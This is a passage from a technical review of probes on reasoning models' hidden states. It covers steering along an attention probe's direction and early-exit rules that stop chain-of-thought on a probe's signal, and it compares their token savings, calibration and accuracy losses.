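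Li and colleagues replaced individual reasoning steps with unrelated text of the same length. When they replaced steps where the answer's probability was already high and barely changing, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. When they replaced a nearby or random step instead, it fell by about 2 points. The effect depended on the task. On PrOntoQA, a logic test, replacing steps of the first kind lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

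Damaging only one step can also understate how much a model relies on its text. Dalton prevented Olmo from attending to the sentence where it uses a carry, and this disrupted the relevant digit about as much as blocking a random sentence did. Blocking the preceding sentence too, which usually states the same carry, lowered the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. These percentages fit a sample of 28 problems, although the paper lists 51 for the analysis. If the sample was 28, the two conditions differ by only seven problems. Blocking the pair also changed digits in other columns, so the model may have lost more than the carry.

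### Steering with an attention probe

The directions steered or removed above come from the output layer or from probes that read one token at a time. These results therefore don't settle whether DeepSeek-R1 uses what Boppana and colleagues' attention probe reads.

An attention probe offers no single obvious direction, because it has learned both what to read from a token and how much weight to give it. Let u be the row of V for option B minus the row for option A, and let g be the gap between the two options' weighted sums. The change to token j's hidden state that raises g fastest is

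αⱼ [u + (u · hⱼ − g) q]

The first term changes what the token contributes, and the second changes its attention weight. Since αⱼ and g depend on every token the probe reads, the best direction differs between tokens and changes as the trace grows.

The invented three-token example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Before the edit, token 2 had a weight of 0.844 and the probe gave B a probability of 96%. Changing token 1's hidden state from (0, −1) to (5, −1) leaves its value for B unchanged but raises its weight from 0.042 to 0.867, and the probability of B falls to 22%. The edit has only changed how the probe weights the tokens. The model doesn't use the probe's query, so there is no reason to expect the model's answer to change.

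A workable test could steer only along u, not q. Researchers could add u to the hidden states at the tokens that the probe weights most heavily. They would then have the model regenerate everything after the first edited token, because the later hidden states were computed from the unedited ones. They would stop the edit before the answer and compare its effect with that of an equally large edit taken from an attention probe trained on an irrelevant label. On the "New World Order" question, they could steer the model from B toward C. If DeepSeek-R1 then wrote fluent reasoning and chose C, while the irrelevant edit left its answer at B, this would be good evidence that the model responds to what the probe reads.

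## Stopping the reasoning early on the probe's signal

If a probe can detect that an answer has settled, an operator can stop the model there and avoid generating the remaining tokens. Researchers call this early exit. A program checks the probe's output after each step, stops the trace once the output meets some condition, and returns an answer.

Boppana and colleagues stop the reasoning when the probe first gives an option letter a probability above a threshold, such as 95%, and return that letter. Scalena and colleagues stop it when the probe predicts final-guess for k sentences in a row, then insert the end marker and their answer suffix and let the model give its own answer. If that never happens, the model finishes its trace.

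Returning the probe's letter as the answer needs no extra tokens and doesn't interrupt the model in an unusual way. But the user gets a letter with no explanation, and every mistake the probe makes becomes a wrong answer. Forced answering also works for open-ended questions, and the model may still answer correctly if the probe stops the reasoning too soon. However, it interrupts the model abruptly, which made forced answers less reliable in the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

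A larger k reduces false alarms but saves less reasoning. Suppose a probe wrongly predicts final-guess for 5% of the sentences before the answer settles, and there are 20 such sentences. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, while the chance of two in a row is about 5%. In practice, the errors are correlated because the probe reads nearly the same sentences each time, so requiring a second prediction reduces false alarms by less than this.

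### Calibration

A confidence threshold is useful only if the probe's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a probe gives its top option a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps. If the probe is well calibrated, that option will be right at about 90 of them. If it is right at only 70, the probe is overconfident, and there are 30 errors instead of the expected 10.

The probes for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B are both well calibrated on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's probe stays well calibrated, but GPT-OSS 120B's becomes overconfident. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may come from using the probe on a new task without retraining. A higher stopping threshold could compensate, but choosing one requires labelled questions from the new task.

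A probe can be well calibrated over whole traces and still be less accurate at early exit than its confidence suggests, because early exit uses only the first step that crosses the threshold. Suppose ten traces each have 20 steps above a 95% threshold, and the probe favours the wrong option at the first such step in three traces and the right option at all the others. The probe is then right at 197 of 200 confident steps, or 98.5%, but early exit gets only seven of the ten questions right. With a threshold slightly below 90%, early exit would have made this mistake on DeepSeek-R1's Python question.

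The threshold also doesn't limit how often the user gets a wrong answer, because the probe predicts the model's choice, which may be wrong.

### Savings on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

For early exit, Boppana and colleagues score the probe's letter against the correct answer, not the model's final one. In their summary for Goodfire, Boppana and colleagues give these results, with a threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1:

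| Model and test | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The losses in the last column look larger when counted as wrong answers. If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy lowers it to 87%, so wrong answers rise from 10% to 13%. Keeping 94.9% would raise them to almost 15%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong answer matters compared with the tokens saved.

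DeepSeek-R1's 100.8% of its full accuracy amounts to one extra correct answer on 157 test questions, so it is not evidence that stopping early improves accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, lowering the threshold to 80% saves more tokens, about 50%, and keeps 97% of the accuracy.

According to the paper's abstract, savings on MMLU-Redux reach 80% "with similar accuracy". The results section gives 68% at the 95% threshold and no threshold for the 80% figure. A lower threshold could well save that much, since the model would stop sooner, but accuracy would probably fall further. The Goodfire summary gives "up to 68%", which is the safer figure because its threshold and accuracy are reported.

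Boppana and colleagues don't compare their rule with a simpler one, such as cutting every trace after a few hundred tokens and asking for an answer. On MMLU-Redux, that might save about as many tokens, because forced answers are already accurate at the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces.

### Stopping after a run of final-guesses

Scalena and colleagues test early exit against such a simple rule, which cuts each trace at a fixed share of its length, from 50% to 95%, and forces an answer. An operator could not use this rule live, because nobody knows how long a trace will be until it ends.

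On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b gets 80% of the questions right with full reasoning and as few as 57% with fixed cuts. Stopping on the probe's signal with k = 1 saves 39% of the tokens and keeps 89% of the full accuracy, or about 71% of questions right. With k = 5, it saves 26% of the tokens and keeps 98% of the full accuracy, or about 78% right.

The same probe also beats fixed cuts on the three tests it was not trained on. It saves 25% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. On ZebraLogic, it saves only 6% while accuracy drops from 97% to 86%, a trade few operators would accept. The probe may have stopped some traces on a confident wrong guess and let most of the others run nearly to the end.

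This paper's abstract also gives a higher figure (55%) than its conclusion (35%). The 55% matches the best median savings for gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-14B in the table of detection rates, while 35% is the best for gpt-oss-20b. All the accuracies above are for gpt-oss-20b, so they don't show how a 55% saving would affect accuracy.

Beating fixed cuts shows that the probe adapts to each trace, but not that the hidden states are needed, since a rule that reads the text or asks for provisional answers can adapt too. Scalena and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison with such rules because they wanted to test whether the probe recognises a good place to stop, not to build the best early-exit method.

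### A linear gate on Qwen3-4B

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* runs a single-token linear probe, called a gate, after each sentence of the reasoning. The gate is trained to predict whether the answer the model would give now matches its final answer, and the model stops reasoning once the gate's output, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. On Qwen3-4B, this saves about 500 tokens per question and lowers accuracy by less than 2%. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, saving 1,000 tokens lowers accuracy by about 4%. One gate trained on all the tasks together does about as well as separate gates for each.

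The paper argues for early exit by reporting that, on average, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changes in only 32% of traces and the model writes 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures vary widely between tasks. The answer changes in 81% of traces on numerical problems, but in only 2% when the model has to pick one tool from a list. The 760-token figure also seems to come from smoothed data that ignores brief changes of answer. Without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550 tokens. A stopping rule could save at most this many on average, because nobody can know during a trace whether the latest change is the last.

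The only baseline is a gate that draws a random number at each sentence and stops the reasoning if the number exceeds the threshold. This gate is very easy to beat. With a threshold of 0.98, it has a 2% chance of stopping at each sentence, so it stops 18% of long traces within the first ten sentences, regardless of the question. A fixed token budget would avoid these early stops unless it were set that low.

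### Rules that read provisional answers

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) makes the comparison that these three earlier papers lack. It compares three kinds of stopping rule. The first gives every question the same token budget. The second forces provisional answers at up to 14 points in a trace, and a small classifier uses those answers and the model's confidence in them to decide whether to stop. The third uses a linear classifier on hidden states. All three must meet the same limit on lost questions, meaning questions that the model gets right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early.

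On MATH-500, the hidden-state rule saves 14.1% of the tokens, while the fixed budget saves 13.7% and the rule based on provisional answers saves 25.2%. On MMLU-Pro, the hidden-state rule does worse than both. This is the best available evidence that reading hidden states may add little to early exit, but it covers only one linear classifier, one model and two tasks. On DeepSeek-R1, an attention probe read the final letter far better than a linear one, so an attention probe might also do better here. Running one under the same limit on lost questions would show whether it does.

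Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saves 20.5% of the tokens on average, almost as much as the 22.7% saved by the rule based on provisional answers. With Qwen3-32B, the rule saves 17 percentage points more than the budget on GSM8K but 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro.

Provisional answers also require extra computation, because the model has to generate each one and some servers have to reprocess the whole trace before reasoning can resume. A probe avoids this by using hidden states that the model has already computed, so its advantage should be greatest where provisional answers require the most computation.

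One of the traces from Dong and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose a stopping rule. They asked Qwen3-32B for the age of a man named Allen in ten years' time, which is 109. These are its provisional answers:

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops after two matching answers would return 99, a partial result that gives Allen's age now. A rule that waits for three would return 109, but only after 1,024 of the trace's 1,060 tokens, too late to save much. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that repeated agreement shows only that the current answer persists, not that the reasoning has finished.

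*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measures how often early-exit rules stop on a wrong answer, across 25 pairs of model and test. Stopping when confidence in a provisional answer exceeds 0.95 gives a wrong answer 44% of the time, and stopping after three matching answers does so 64% of the time. These figures make early exit look worse than it is, because they include questions that the model would also have got wrong with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues exclude those questions by counting only the ones that the model gets right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early.

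Thresholds also transfer badly between settings. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) applies two published rules to 768 questions. The first requires a confidence of 0.95, but the highest confidence on any provisional answer is 0.86, so no answer qualifies. The second requires ten matching answers in a row. It stops early on 765 questions, but only 522 of the 768 answers are correct.

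Dong and colleagues deal with this by testing each candidate rule on questions with known answers from the task where they will use it. If a single rule really lost 5% of questions, the chance of losing none in 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or slightly less than 5%. After seeing no losses in 59 questions, we can therefore be about 95% confident that the rule's true loss rate is below 5%. The guarantee holds only for that task. When they moved rules to a different test, losses exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs, and recalibrating on the new test brought them back below it. A probe that transfers without retraining may still need labelled questions to set its threshold.

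### Reasoning that continues after the end marker

Early exit by forced answering works as intended only if the model stops reasoning when a program inserts the end marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models often continue. They ran four models on five tests with two early-exit methods, one based on confidence and one on matching answers. After the inserted marker, a model sometimes kept reasoning in what should have been its answer, with phrases such as "wait", and later wrote a second end marker.

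With the confidence method, this happened in 34% of cases for QwQ-32B and 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1% for Qwen3-14B. For the distilled model on MATH-500, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning on its own, but the rate rose to about 40% when early exit removed more than 90% of the trace.

The longer answers cancel much of the saving. The table adds up the average tokens for reasoning and answer with the confidence method:

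| Model | Reasoning tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 14B | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 9% |

A study that counts only the tokens before the marker would report 44% for QwQ-32B, almost five times the real saving.

Koh and colleagues then made the distilled model attend more to the inserted marker by adding a constant to the marker's attention score. The share of answers with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer became about half as long. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 answers in which the model had originally kept reasoning. The continued reasoning had therefore been making up for some of what early exit removed.

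This problem probably has little effect on Scalena and colleagues' results. Their suffix leads straight into a boxed answer, and when Koh and colleagues inserted a similar template after the marker, only 1.6% of answers contained a second marker. It doesn't affect Boppana and colleagues' results, since they return the probe's letter. But an operator who wants the model to write a normal explanation after stopping can't use either method as it stands, and would have to count the whole output to know the real saving.

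### What unchanged accuracy shows

When early exit keeps a model's accuracy, the stopping points were good enough for the answers on that test. It doesn't follow that the removed text had no effect, because gains and losses can cancel out. Dong and colleagues give the relation as

accuracy with full reasoning − accuracy with early exit = share lost − share gained

The share gained is the questions that the model gets right by stopping early but would have got wrong had it kept reasoning. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with either method, though early exit loses five questions and gains five others. Accuracy is the same, but the removed reasoning would have changed ten answers. DeepSeek-R1's 100.8% on GPQA-Diamond could be the net result of such gains and losses.

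Scalena and colleagues point out that even if no answer changed, the removed text may have served a purpose during training that can't be seen in a single run. They also warn against early exit in medical, legal or safety-critical work, where even a few answers cut short may be too many. Scalena and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues already have the early and full answers for every trace, so both groups could report the correct answers lost to early exit separately from those gained.
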